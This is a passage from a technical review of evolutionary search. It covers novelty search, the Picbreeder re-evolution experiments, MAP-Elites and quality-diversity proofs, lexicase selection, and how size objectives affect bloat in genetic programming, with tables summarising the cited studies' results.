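5. Natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have produced their most impressive results without a single fixed goal.
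6. Ignoring the goal can therefore sometimes be the better way to reach it, and it may be impossible to pursue the most ambitious goals on purpose.

The maze results support the weaker part of the conclusion, that ignoring the goal sometimes works better. They also show how a reward based on closeness to the goal can discard stepping stones. Some rewards, such as the shortest-path reward, measure closeness in a less misleading way.

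The examples from nature and culture are weaker evidence. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that inventors and artists have goals, which differ and conflict. That history supports searching with many goals at least as well as searching with none. The processes behind these successes also ran for a very long time and produced countless failures, so the examples don't show how many evaluations such a search needs.

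Lehman and Stanley tested the claim about ambition on 360 randomly generated mazes, whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 squares. They ran novelty search, reward-based search and random selection ten times on each maze, this time evolving short programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes and made better use of extra generations. But its success rate fell as the routes got longer, and none of the methods reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes longer than 80 squares. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative support for the idea that some goals are out of reach for any search that starts from scratch. These results also mean that novelty search, though less easily misled, is not a dependable way to reach one specific, distant goal.

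### Picbreeder and the images that evolution could not find again

The most direct evidence about stepping stones comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small neural network generated each image by computing the brightness of every pixel from its position. A user saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked as parents, and repeated this with the offspring. Other users could continue from any published result. One lineage led to a recognisable skull in 74 generations, by way of images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

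Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the same algorithm and the same kind of network. They replaced the users with a reward for similarity to the target image, based on the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They increased the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations. Each target had 20 runs:

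| Target | Successful runs | Average generations (original) | Average connections (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | – (5) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | – (90) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 | – (74) | – (57) |

Evolution guided by the reward did succeed in 19 of 20 runs when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple image and evolved only its five connection weights. They also argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would make the search worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a better measure would penalise them more severely.

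This is good evidence that similarity to the final image is a poor way to identify its ancestors. It is much weaker evidence that searching without a goal would do better, because Picbreeder's users could stop at anything they liked, while the automated search had to reproduce one particular image. Woolley and Stanley note that it is virtually impossible for a person to evolve the skull again from scratch, and that users who want a specific image often find the site frustrating. They also did not run novelty search on the six targets.

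The skull's generation count has a similar problem because it covers only the lineage that led to the skull and leaves out the others that users explored. That lineage's 74 generations of 15 images come to 1,110 images, compared with 4.5 million evaluations in each failed run. Also, the ten failed skull runs that Woolley and Stanley describe individually ended with networks of 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. The search may have stalled before its networks grew large enough, and the study does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the settings that control growth.

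Later work shows that having a target did not by itself cause the failure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull with gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. They first had to rearrange the network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original wiring. The reproduced image looks identical, but the network that generates it is disorganised internally. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing any weight in the new network distorts the image.

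This fits Woolley and Stanley's finding that even the successful runs produced needlessly large networks. They suggest that rewarding similarity leads the search to fix an image piece by piece, adding structure each time, instead of discovering a principle such as symmetry. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) found a practical disadvantage of the trained copies. When networks were repeatedly retrained on part of an image, the copies damaged the rest of it much more than the Picbreeder networks did. Lehman and Stanley describe the loss of internal quality as a possible form of Goodhart's law.

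It is still unclear how much of this difference comes from the target. In Picbreeder, unlike in gradient descent, people choose the parents and networks grow from almost nothing, and either could have produced the tidier structure.

### How much the descriptor already contains

Novelty search ignores the task reward but still uses knowledge of the task, through the choice of descriptor. In the maze, the robot succeeds by ending up in a certain place, and the descriptor records where it ends up. If the descriptor instead recorded how often the robot turned left and right, spinning on the spot in a new pattern would count as novel, and there would be little selection pressure to explore the maze.

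*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* notes that choosing a descriptor requires prior knowledge of the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who chose the descriptor.

In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated robots that finished in the same square as identical. Performance hardly changed until the grid was very coarse. With only 16 squares, novelty search took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with exact positions. Novelty search can therefore work with coarse positions, provided that places far apart in the maze still count as different.

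They also used f as the descriptor, so that a robot was novel if its distance from the goal was new. The search then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Every point on a circle around the goal has the same f, so a robot on the correct route can look familiar because another robot is in a dead end at the same distance. These two tests suggest that which behaviours a descriptor groups together matters more than how much information it contains.

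The same paper on critical factors defines descendant fitness probability as how likely a candidate's descendants are to reach a certain task reward, and uses it to predict when changing the descriptor will help. A descriptor that groups a stepping stone with a dead end hides a difference in what their descendants could become, even if both have the same score now.

### Large and unbounded behaviour spaces

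If novelty search ends up sampling behaviours evenly, its chance of success should depend on how much of the behaviour space counts as success. A goal circle with a radius of five units covers about 79 square units. If the robots' final positions were spread evenly over a floor of 40,000 square units, about one in 500 would be inside the circle. On a floor ten times as large, about one in 5,000 would be, and on an unlimited floor the chance would shrink towards zero as the search spread out.

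Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two walls of the hard maze so that the robot could drive out into open space. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 in the closed maze. Selection on f did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, so novelty search had lost nearly all of its advantage.

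A descriptor with many numbers need not slow the search much. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, the descriptor had 400 numbers, but the search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to NEAT, which tries simple networks before complicated ones and so reaches orderly behaviours before chaotic ones. The maze probably helped too, because a robot's position at one moment largely determines where it can be at the next. Its possible paths therefore fill only a tiny part of the 400-dimensional space. A high-dimensional space can be manageable if the task restricts movement within it, but even a two-dimensional space is too large if it is unbounded.

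### Novelty that teaches something and novelty that is cheap

Novelty search failed in the open maze because novelty was too easy to achieve there. Inside the walls, a robot has to get around an obstacle to finish somewhere new, and the task requires that same ability. Outside the walls, a robot only has to leave at a slightly different angle. It may earn the same novelty score, but its controller isn't useful for reaching the goal.

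In the walking experiment, the simulated physics limited the possible behaviours, as the walls did in the maze. A robot can fall over immediately in only a limited number of ways, so a controller eventually has to keep it upright to do anything new. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that novelty search also helps by favouring candidates whose offspring vary widely in behaviour. Lineages that easily produce new behaviours are the first to reach empty regions of the behaviour space and multiply there.

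Lehman and Stanley's 2008 paper also proposes evolving a checkers player that tries to lose to an expert in new ways until it runs out of ways to lose and starts to win. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because there are astronomically many different losing games, and making a different bad move is much easier than making a good one. Unless the descriptor groups losses by something related to skill, the search could keep finding new ones indefinitely.

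Novelty search can find behaviours that are new but uninteresting. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared it with random sampling as a way of collecting distinct group behaviours in swarms of simple robots. Novelty search brought only minimal gains on average, and random sampling always did better when the behaviour descriptor came from an image-recognition network. The paper attributes this to novelty search collecting more uninteresting behaviours, about 5% more even with hand-crafted descriptors.

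*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied searches where language models write the new candidates. The average novelty of a model's candidates did not predict how well its search performed, but the frequency of improvements did. This correlation across models does not test the effect of selecting for novelty, but it is another reason not to treat a high novelty score as a sign of progress.

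### Minimal criteria novelty search

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley introduced a remedy called minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a novelty of zero to any candidate that fails a basic requirement. The rest compete on novelty as usual. The method follows the rule of setting a minimum on one score and maximising another, in this case novelty. The idea comes from biology, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to survive long enough to reproduce.

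In the open maze, for example, the robot could be required to finish inside the original walls. Driving off into empty space would then score nothing, and a controller would again have to get past obstacles to be novel. In the 2010 experiments on two maze tasks, the method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or selection on f. Lehman and Stanley recommend it for tasks where large parts of the behaviour space are uninteresting.

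*SCOPE* (2026) uses a similar rule in a system that evolves scoring programs to guide other searches. Programs can compete on novelty only if they pass a quality check, because selecting for novelty alone could preserve programs that are different but consistently ineffective.

Designing the requirement takes knowledge, as designing the descriptor does. A requirement that is too strict removes stepping stones, as a minimum of 2 on f did in the row of six. If no candidate in the first population meets the requirement, they all score zero and selection is random, so the designer may have to supply a starting candidate that meets it.

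A minimal criterion also doesn't reward a candidate for exceeding the minimum. Plain novelty search has the same limitation. It may find a robot that walks, but it will refine the walk only if the better walk also happens to be new. A designer who wants the best candidate, not just one that works, has to use f in selection again.

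## Combining novelty or diversity with task reward

A search can bring the task reward f back into selection by adding it to the novelty score or by treating the two as separate Pareto objectives. It can also keep f as the only score and compare each candidate only with others that behave similarly.

### Weighted sums, Pareto selection and thresholds

According to *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015), Cuccu and Gomez proposed in 2011 to score candidates by a weighted sum of novelty and f. They wanted to help novelty search in very large behaviour spaces, such as the maze with missing walls.

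*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) compared the main published methods for rewarding diverse behaviour on three robot tasks, with two ways of encoding the controllers. Rewarding diversity substantially improved the search on all three tasks and with both encodings. The most efficient methods treated diversity as a separate objective alongside the task reward.

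A general-purpose measure of diversity did at least as well as measures designed for each task. It was based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. Two robots whose behaviour is recorded as 110100 and 100110, for example, are at distance 2. A designer can therefore sometimes get the benefit of diversity without knowing which behaviours matter.

Mouret and Doncieux's diversity measure compares each candidate with the whole current population and keeps no archive. When Gomes and colleagues tested this measure without the task reward, it did significantly worse than every other version of novelty search they tried. A measure that explores poorly by itself can apparently still help when the task reward also guides the search.

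The most direct test of whether a combination beats novelty or f alone comes from Gomes and colleagues, who ran six selection rules on six mazes. In the maze called Hard, the dead ends are deceptive but only about 30% of the space is irrelevant to reaching the goal. Zigzag is not deceptive, but about 60% of its space is irrelevant. The figure is about 85% in Subset, which also has narrow corridors, and 99.5% in Open, where the robot can drive away from the maze. Each rule had 30 runs per maze, or 180 in total:

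| Selection rule | Result |
|---|---|
| f alone | Significantly fewer successes than the best two rules |
| Novelty alone | Significantly fewer successes than the best two rules |
| Half novelty, half f | Joint best |
| Three quarters novelty, one quarter f | Little better than novelty alone |
| Pareto selection on novelty and f, using NSGA-II | Joint best |
| Novelty, but zero for candidates below the median f | No general advantage over novelty alone |

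The comparison was fair to the single-score searches in some important ways. Gomes and colleagues first tuned the archive and the number of neighbours for novelty search. They also used a mutation rate of 0.25, which was in the best range for both novelty and f in later tests.

Pareto selection also meant replacing the usual selection method with NSGA-II and switching off part of NEAT, the algorithm that evolved the networks. These changes could account for some of its gain. The equal-weight sum was just as successful without them, so it is clearer evidence that combining novelty with f helps.

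Pareto selection explored the mazes significantly more evenly than the equal-weight sum. It explored only slightly less evenly than novelty alone, and it found solutions faster and more consistently. Gomes and colleagues therefore advise caution with weighted sums when the behaviour space is vast.

The poor result for the 75% weight shows how sensitive a weighted sum can be to the choice of weight. Earlier studies found that the best novelty weight was anywhere from 50% to 80%, so a weight that works on one task may lose most of the benefit on another.

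The row of six positions shows why the median rule can fail. Suppose a population has two candidates at position 2, one at position 3 and one at position 4. Their task rewards are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the median is 2.5. The rule gives a novelty of zero to the candidates at positions 3 and 4, which are the stepping stones to position 5. In the experiments, the rule beat plain novelty search in the less deceptive mazes, Star and Zigzag, but did worse in the highly deceptive ones, Hard and Multi. In earlier work on robot swarms, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) found it about as good as a weighted sum.

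### A weight that changes when progress stalls

A fixed weight on novelty stays the same throughout the run, although novelty is most useful when the search is stuck. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a weight that changes during the run, with much larger neural networks than those in the early novelty experiments.

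Their starting point was an evolution strategy, or ES, which keeps one set of network weights, θ, instead of a population of separate candidates. In each generation, it makes n copies of θ and adds random noise σεᵢ to each. It scores the copies and then moves θ towards the ones that did well:

θ ← θ + α/(nσ) × Σ scoreᵢ × εᵢ

Here α sets the size of the step. Conti and colleagues compared four scores:

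- f alone (ES)
- novelty N alone (NS-ES)
- the average of f and N (NSR-ES)
- wf + (1 − w)N, where w changes during the run (NSRA-ES)

Novelty and reward can have very different scales, so NSR-ES replaces each with its rank among the copies before averaging. Ranking discards the size of each difference, so a tiny gain in novelty can cancel a large loss of reward.

In the row of six, suppose θ is at position 3, the archive contains positions 1, 2 and 3, and the algorithm tries copies at positions 2 and 4. Position 2 has the higher f and position 4 is more novel. If the better rank counts as 0.5 and the worse as −0.5, the sum in the formula is 1 − 2w, and a positive sum moves θ to the right. With w = 1, θ moves back towards the local optimum. With w = 0.5, the two scores cancel and θ does not move. With any lower w, θ moves right, towards position 4. Once θ is at position 4, position 5 is better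 than position 3 on both f and novelty, so every w leads to the best candidate.

Exact cancellation is unlikely with many copies, but the example shows why a fixed mixture can fail in a valley that a changing one would cross. NSRA-ES starts with w = 1, so it follows only f at first. If performance stagnates for a set number of generations, it lowers w until performance improves, then raises w again.

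The three novelty methods can also train several networks side by side. Each generation, the algorithm chooses one network to update, with probability proportional to its novelty. Networks with novelties of 6, 3 and 1 would have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. The networks share an archive, so each one's novelty depends on how much it differs from the others as well as from its own past. Every method, including plain ES, returned the network with the highest average reward found during training.

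Conti and colleagues first trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using its final position as the behaviour descriptor. They then made the task deceptive by rewarding distance travelled in one direction and placing a three-sided enclosure just in front of the starting point, so a robot that only walks forwards ends up inside it.

| Method | Ordinary walking | Walking with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| f alone | Significantly better than novelty alone and the fixed mixture | Caught in a local optimum |
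| Novelty alone | Learned to walk, but with a lower final reward | Better than f alone |
| Fixed mixture | Learned faster than novelty alone, but ended about level with it | Better than f alone |
| Changing mixture | No significant difference from f alone | Better than f alone |

The novelty methods also improved on plain ES in Atari video games. The ordinary walking task is more informative about what a designer loses by adding novelty where it isn't needed. The fixed mixture lowered the final reward on that task, but the changing mixture did not detectably lower it, as expected of a method that follows f alone until progress stalls.

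However, stalling is an imperfect sign of a local optimum. A search also stalls when it has found the best solution, and lowering w then wastes evaluations but doesn't harm the returned answer. A search can also keep making small gains for a long time while heading toward a local optimum, so novelty may come too late.

### MAP-Elites and local competition

Quality-diversity methods keep the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. In Lehman and Stanley's early version from 2011, each candidate had one score for novelty and another for how many of its nearest neighbours in behaviour it outperformed. Mouret and Clune simplified the idea in 2015 with MAP-Elites, which has become the most popular quality-diversity method.

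MAP-Elites works as follows:

1. Divide the behaviour space into cells, each with room for one candidate.
2. Generate some random candidates and measure the behaviour and task reward of each.
3. Put each candidate in the cell for its behaviour. If the cell already has an occupant, keep the one with the higher f.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate a copy of its candidate.
5. Place the offspring by the same rule as in step 3, and repeat from step 4.

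If the task is to make a six-legged robot run fast, the descriptor could be the share of time each leg touches the ground. A fast gait that uses all six legs then never competes with a slower gait that hardly uses the left front leg. The slower gait may become useful if that leg breaks, and supplying such alternatives was one of the original reasons for building this kind of archive.

This algorithm has no novelty score, so there is no weight to set. Diversity affects selection only by determining which candidates compete with each other. Parent selection doesn't use f, so a poor candidate that is the best of its kind has the same chance of producing offspring as the best candidate overall.

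If each position in the row of six is its own cell, a search that starts at position 1 and moves one place at a time fills positions 2 through 6 in order, because each new cell is empty when the search reaches it. The search returns position 5, which has the highest f. Numbering the positions from the right does not change the result, although it trapped plain Pareto selection.

MAP-Elites is slower because it keeps breeding from positions that Global SEMO discards. If steps left and right are equally likely, MAP-Elites needs 18 offspring on average to get from position 2 to position 5, compared with 12 for Global SEMO, which has already discarded position 1. The gap widens later in a run, because Global SEMO also discards positions 2 to 4 once it finds position 5, while MAP-Elites keeps them.

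Cell size matters too. If each cell covers two neighbouring positions, position 3 enters an empty cell, but position 4 has to compete with it and loses by 1 to 2, so the search can't cross the valley by single steps. Cells that are too large therefore bring back the competition that removes stepping stones. Making them too small spreads the search over many near-identical behaviours. Six legs with ten intervals each give a million cells, so once the archive is full, the search picks any particular stepping stone as a parent only once in a million offspring.

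Researchers judge these methods by the best f, the share of cells filled (coverage) and the sum of f over all stored candidates (the QD-score). These measures can rank searches differently. In the row of six, an archive with every position except 5 has a QD-score of 11, while an archive with only position 5 scores 5. Someone who needs a single solution would still want the second, because its best f is higher.

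### Proofs that diversity can help find good solutions

In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) asked whether MAP-Elites can be faster than a standard algorithm even when only one good solution is needed. They compared it with the (μ+1)-EA, whose population size they set to the number of cells in MAP-Elites. Both algorithms pick a parent at random and flip each of its n bits with probability 1/n. They differ only in what an offspring must compete with, which is the occupant of its own cell in MAP-Elites and the worst member of the whole population in the (μ+1)-EA.

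The proofs cover two classes of problem. One is set cover, which involves covering m elements with sets at minimum total cost. Qian and colleagues used the number of elements covered as the behaviour descriptor and proved that MAP-Elites finds a solution costing at most ln m + 1 times the minimum in expected polynomial time, if the most expensive set costs at most exponentially more than the cheapest. Global SEMO has a guarantee of the same order.

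They also gave an example where the standard algorithm needs exponential time on average to do better than a very expensive solution. With four sets and three elements, it looks like this:

| Set | Elements covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 |

The best solution is B, C and D, at a cost of 3. Set A alone also covers every element, and it scores better than every solution except the best one because f heavily penalises uncovered elements. To get from A to the best solution, the standard algorithm has to drop A and add B, C and D in a single mutation.

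MAP-Elites keeps the empty solution, a solution that covers one element at a cost of 1, and a solution that covers two at a cost of 2. Solution A doesn't compete with any of these because it covers three elements and so belongs to a different cell. When the search adds the last set with a cost of 1, the new solution also covers three elements, and it replaces A because its total cost is only 3.

In the general version there are n sets, and the expensive one costs 2ⁿ. Qian and colleagues derive the exponential average from one very unlikely case, in which a random starting candidate contains only the expensive set and copies of that candidate then fill the population. For n = 100, this has a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹¹³, but escaping afterwards takes about 10²⁰⁰ attempts, so even this rare case makes the average enormous.

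As with vertex cover, little can be inferred about ordinary runs from the average alone, but here ordinary runs should fail as well. About half the random starting candidates include the expensive set, and the penalty ranks all of these above any candidate that leaves an element uncovered. Candidates with the expensive set will almost always take over the population before the search has assembled all the cheap sets.

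### Choosing items under a limit

The other class of problem is choosing at most k items from n to maximise a value that never falls when an item is added and that has diminishing returns, at least approximately. An example is choosing where to put sensors whose coverage overlaps.

Here the descriptor is the number of items chosen. With exact diminishing returns, MAP-Elites has the same guarantee as Global SEMO: it reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value in an expected time of order n²(log n + k). The proof follows candidates from one cell to the next. From any set of fewer than k items, adding some single item closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best value. If k is 10, each such addition leaves at most 90% of the gap, so ten leave at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. As k grows, this bound approaches 1/e, about 37%.

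If returns diminish only approximately, the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), where γ measures how close the problem is to exact diminishing returns. The guarantee falls to about 39% when γ is 0.5. Qian and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more.

The standard algorithm fails on an example with two groups of sets, as in the vertex cover problem. The best choice is the whole smaller group, which has just over n/3 sets and exactly reaches the limit. Choosing the same number of sets from the larger group gives only about half the value, and improving on that choice requires many simultaneous changes. The average time to escape is exponential, again because of a very unlikely sequence of events.

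This example is weaker evidence that diversity helps. A random candidate contains about half of all the sets, which is over the limit, and f is −1 for every candidate over the limit, however large the excess. For large n, the standard algorithm therefore typically starts on a plateau where f doesn't distinguish candidates closer to the limit from those further away. MAP-Elites can leave the plateau because a candidate with fewer sets enters an empty cell.

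A penalty that grew with the excess would also guide the standard algorithm. Starting from an ordinary mixture of the two groups, the algorithm could then steadily raise f by swapping sets from the larger group for sets from the smaller one. On typical runs, much of the archive's advantage in this example may come from compensating for an uninformative penalty, which a designer could fix without an archive.

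Qian and colleagues also note that the known time bounds for MAP-Elites match those for Global SEMO. The proofs therefore support keeping different kinds of partial solution, but they don't show that MAP-Elites' cells do this better than Pareto dominance. The paper leaves open whether MAP-Elites can be much faster than Global SEMO on some problem.

### Descriptors unrelated to quality

Both proofs use a descriptor that leads towards good solutions. Counting the items chosen, for example, gives the search a route from the empty set up to the limit. A designer working on a less familiar problem may not know which descriptor would do this.

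Conti and colleagues call a descriptor aligned with the task if reaching new behaviours tends to encourage what the task rewards. The humanoid's final position is aligned with walking, but it leaves out other parts of the reward, such as energy use and the force of impacts. They suspect that this is why optimising novelty alone scored lower than optimising f. They also suspect that a descriptor covering everything in the reward would close the gap but need much more computation.

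A search with local competition can still fail if its descriptor is unaligned. Suppose MAP-Elites runs in a deceptive maze and records only whether the robot finishes facing north, south, east or west. Each of the four cells keeps the robot that finishes at the shortest straight-line distance from the goal. All four robots can finish in the same dead end, facing different ways. The archive is then full and as diverse as the descriptor can measure, but it contains no stepping stone to the goal.

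Pugh, Soros and Stanley studied this problem in complex mazes, in a paper collected in Long, Aaron and Doncieux (2018), *Evolvability, Environments, Embodiment, & Emergence in Robotics*. They proposed using several descriptors in the same run, so that the one a user cares about doesn't also have to lead the search to good solutions. In the four-cell example, final position could guide exploration, and the direction the robot faced could determine which collection of robots the user received.

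Doncieux and Mouret argue in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* (2013) that when several measures of behavioural difference seem reasonable, using them all could work better than picking one. A search can average the measures, which means calculating every one in each generation, or switch between them at random, which takes less computation.

Using several descriptors reduces the risk of relying on a bad one, but at least one has to separate stepping stones from dead ends. Adding facing direction to the number of left turns would create more cells without making the maze easier to solve.

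### Splitting the task reward instead

A search can also preserve different kinds of candidate without a behaviour descriptor. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split the task reward into many parts and used lexicase selection, which shuffles the parts each time it chooses a parent. It starts with the whole population, keeps only the candidates that are best on the first part, and uses each later part to choose among those still tied, until one candidate is left or the parts run out. Lexicographic selection, by contrast, uses a fixed order.

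One of their test problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. The task reward is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. With four objectives, each counts the squares visited in one quarter of the board. Three candidates might score:

| Candidate | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
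| A | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 26 |

Lexicase selection picks A if quarter 1 or 2 comes first, and C if quarter 3 or 4 does. A and C therefore each become parents half the time, while B never does, although selection on the total would favour B because it has the highest total. Pareto selection could not rank the three.

This difference from Pareto selection matters when there are many objectives, because dominance then separates few candidates, as in Jensen's runs with a helper objective for every job. Lexicase selection still ranks candidates under any given ordering of the objectives.

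Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites on the knight's tour and a robot maze. They gave both methods the same total number of evaluations and the same kind of mutation, and ran each ten times. On the knight's tour, lexicase selection with 16 or 64 objectives produced longer tours than MAP-Elites.

In the deceptive maze, the reward for moving towards the goal was split according to where the robot earned it. MAP-Elites and all the split versions reached the best possible score, but the split versions got there faster. Lexicase selection on the undivided reward did not. This control shows that the benefit came from splitting the reward rather than from another feature of the algorithm.

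The split versions also had higher QD-scores than MAP-Elites on both problems, although they never used the descriptor in selection. Preserving candidates that are good at different parts of a task can evidently produce varied behaviour without selecting for it.

The results only partly support the title's claim. On the tour problem, MAP-Elites used the knight's final square as its descriptor, which gives little information about which squares remain unvisited or how to change a tour to include them. A better descriptor might have narrowed the gap. The position-based split of the maze reward also contains spatial information, much like a descriptor based on where the robot ends up.

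Boldi and colleagues also split the maze reward by time, so that each objective covered one portion of the run. They found that the best score in the deceptive maze was competitive with that of the position-based version. Splitting by time doesn't require knowing which places matter, so this result partly addresses the objection above.

The choice of split mattered more when the aim was to reach as many places as possible with little energy. With 64 objectives based on position, lexicase selection had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites. But Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better on such non-deceptive tasks, and that a split unrelated to the desired variety may lead to poor exploration. So a user who wants a varied collection still has to decide what should vary.

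The method also needs a task reward that can be split into useful parts. If a robot receives no reward until the end of an attempt, splitting the reward by time puts all of it in the last portion and leaves the others at zero, so lexicase selection ranks the candidates exactly as f does.

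## Program size, connection cost and age as secondary objectives

Program size, the cost of a network's connections and the age of a lineage contain almost no information about the task, unlike behaviour descriptors and split rewards. A short program is no closer to the right answer than a long one, and a new candidate is usually worse than an old one. Each measure has still improved some searches as an auxiliary objective, although size has ruined others.

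### Bloat

In genetic programming, programs tend to keep growing during a run without scoring better, which researchers call bloat. For example, x + 1 can turn into x + 1 + (y − y), which has the same task reward f but takes longer to run. Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, list two objections to bloat: it wastes computing time, and many researchers believe that complex programs generalise less well to new data. Dignum and Poli attribute bloat to crossover, which produces many very short programs. These usually score badly, so selection on f removes them and the average size rises.

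Designers can cap program size, but they have to guess how large a program the task needs. A size penalty requires them to choose a weight, and breaking fitness ties in favor of smaller programs has little effect when ties are rare. Making size a second Pareto objective avoids all three problems.

In *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001) used both program size and diversity as secondary objectives. They tested the method on even parity, where a program must report whether an even number of its three, four or five true-or-false inputs are true. They kept only non-dominated programs, so their populations were extremely small. The search still found correct programs for all three versions, of what they believed to be the minimum size, and was efficient compared with published results for basic genetic programming.

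In the same year, Bleuler and colleagues proposed combining the size objective with SPEA2, a multi-objective algorithm that scores a candidate partly by how many others it dominates. In 2003, de Jong and Pollack reported that a size objective greatly reduced bloat on three test problems and significantly improved f for a given amount of computation. Some of that gain may come from short programs running faster, which leaves time to evaluate more of them.

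It is less obvious why keeping many small programs that don't work would help a search find one that does. They may be partial solutions that crossover can join together, or they may just make the population more diverse.

### Collapse to one-node programs

A size objective can also fill the population with useless programs. The smallest possible program has one node, such as an input or a constant, and only another one-node program with a lower error can dominate it.

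Six-input parity shows how a size objective can harm the search. There are 64 possible inputs, and any program that ignores one of the six gets exactly 32 right, because changing the ignored input changes the correct answer but not the program's output. A program that combines five inputs with XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, has nine nodes and 32 errors, and needs only one more XOR to compute full parity. But a program consisting of a single input also has 32 errors and only one node, so it dominates the nine-node program despite being further from a solution.

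Crossover produces a one-node program whenever it replaces one whole parent with a single leaf from the other. Two one-node parents can produce only one-node offspring, so crossover alone cannot reverse the process. When Badran and Rockett ran the six-input parity problem with crossover and no mutation, the population of 100 collapsed to one-node programs in all of many tens of runs. With one type of crossover, the collapse took about ten generations.

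De Jong and Pollack had seen the same collapse and concluded that a search with a size objective needs an explicit measure to preserve diversity. Badran and Rockett noticed that they had introduced their diversity measure and mutation at the same time, so either could have prevented the collapse. Badran and Rockett therefore added mutation alone, which prevented collapse on parity and on four classification tasks with every combination of operators they tried.

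Mutation prevented collapse when it could replace an entire program with a new random one, even if it did nothing else. Mutation that could change everything except the program's root did not prevent collapse. Rejecting programs below a minimum size did not help either, because the population then collapsed to exactly that minimum.

Badran and Rockett mutated every offspring in these runs. When they lowered the mutation probability to between 25% and 75%, the population partly collapsed. In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) found that mutation was not enough to prevent collapse, perhaps because it accounted for only a tenth of the variation in their main settings. Their task was symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data. In 30 runs on one data set with NSGA-II, one-node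 programs always made up more than 30% of the population, and programs with more than 20 nodes hardly ever appeared.

### Giving fewer places to small programs

Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the offspring of small programs. They collected accurate programs of many sizes from separate runs, mutated and recombined them, and counted how often the offspring were highly accurate. Larger parents produced highly accurate offspring more often. In crossover, the size of the parent that supplied most of the offspring's code mattered, but the other parent's size made little difference.

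They then changed NSGA-II to limit how many programs of each size can survive. The limit depends on how often parents of that size have just produced offspring more accurate than the population's median. If ten-node parents succeed in 40% of attempts and one-node parents in 4%, ten-node programs get ten times as many places as one-node programs.

Liu and colleagues compared this version with seven other methods on ten data sets, with 30 runs each. They measured the range of combinations of accuracy and size that the best programs dominated. On test data, this version was significantly better in 50 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worse in one. A much simpler method, which gives duplicate programs the lowest priority for survival, did almost as well. This version was better than the simpler method on two data sets, worse on one and not significantly different on seven. Controlling duplicates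 also helped in Jensen's scheduling experiments.

Liu and colleagues wanted formulas that people can understand, so the measure they used rewards programs for being small as well as accurate. Small size was thus a second goal, and their results do not show whether it helped the search find more accurate programs.

*A Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Size Diversity for Symbolic Regression Problem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy with and without the size objective. It tests standard genetic programming on f alone, NSGA-II on f and size, and NSGA-II on f and size diversity, which penalises a program according to how many others in the population have a similar size. The table gives the average test error of the most accurate program, with its average number of nodes in brackets. Always predicting the average target value would give an error of about 1.

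| Data set | f alone | f and size | f and size diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.363 (98.2) | 0.574 (8.7) | 0.280 (90.3) |
| Boston | 0.234 (82.2) | 0.451 (5.0) | 0.225 (85.1) |
| Concrete | 0.272 (96.7) | 0.508 (8.3) | 0.206 (92.5) |
| Dow chemical | 0.458 (95.8) | 0.871 (3.1) | 0.449 (73.3) |
| Energy: cooling | 0.244 (90.3) | 0.175 (7.2) | 0.106 (61.7) |
| Energy: heating | 0.228 (88.4) | 0.194 (6.0) | 0.064 (61.6) |
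| Yacht | 0.107 (94.7) | 0.347 (6.0) | 0.052 (75.8) |

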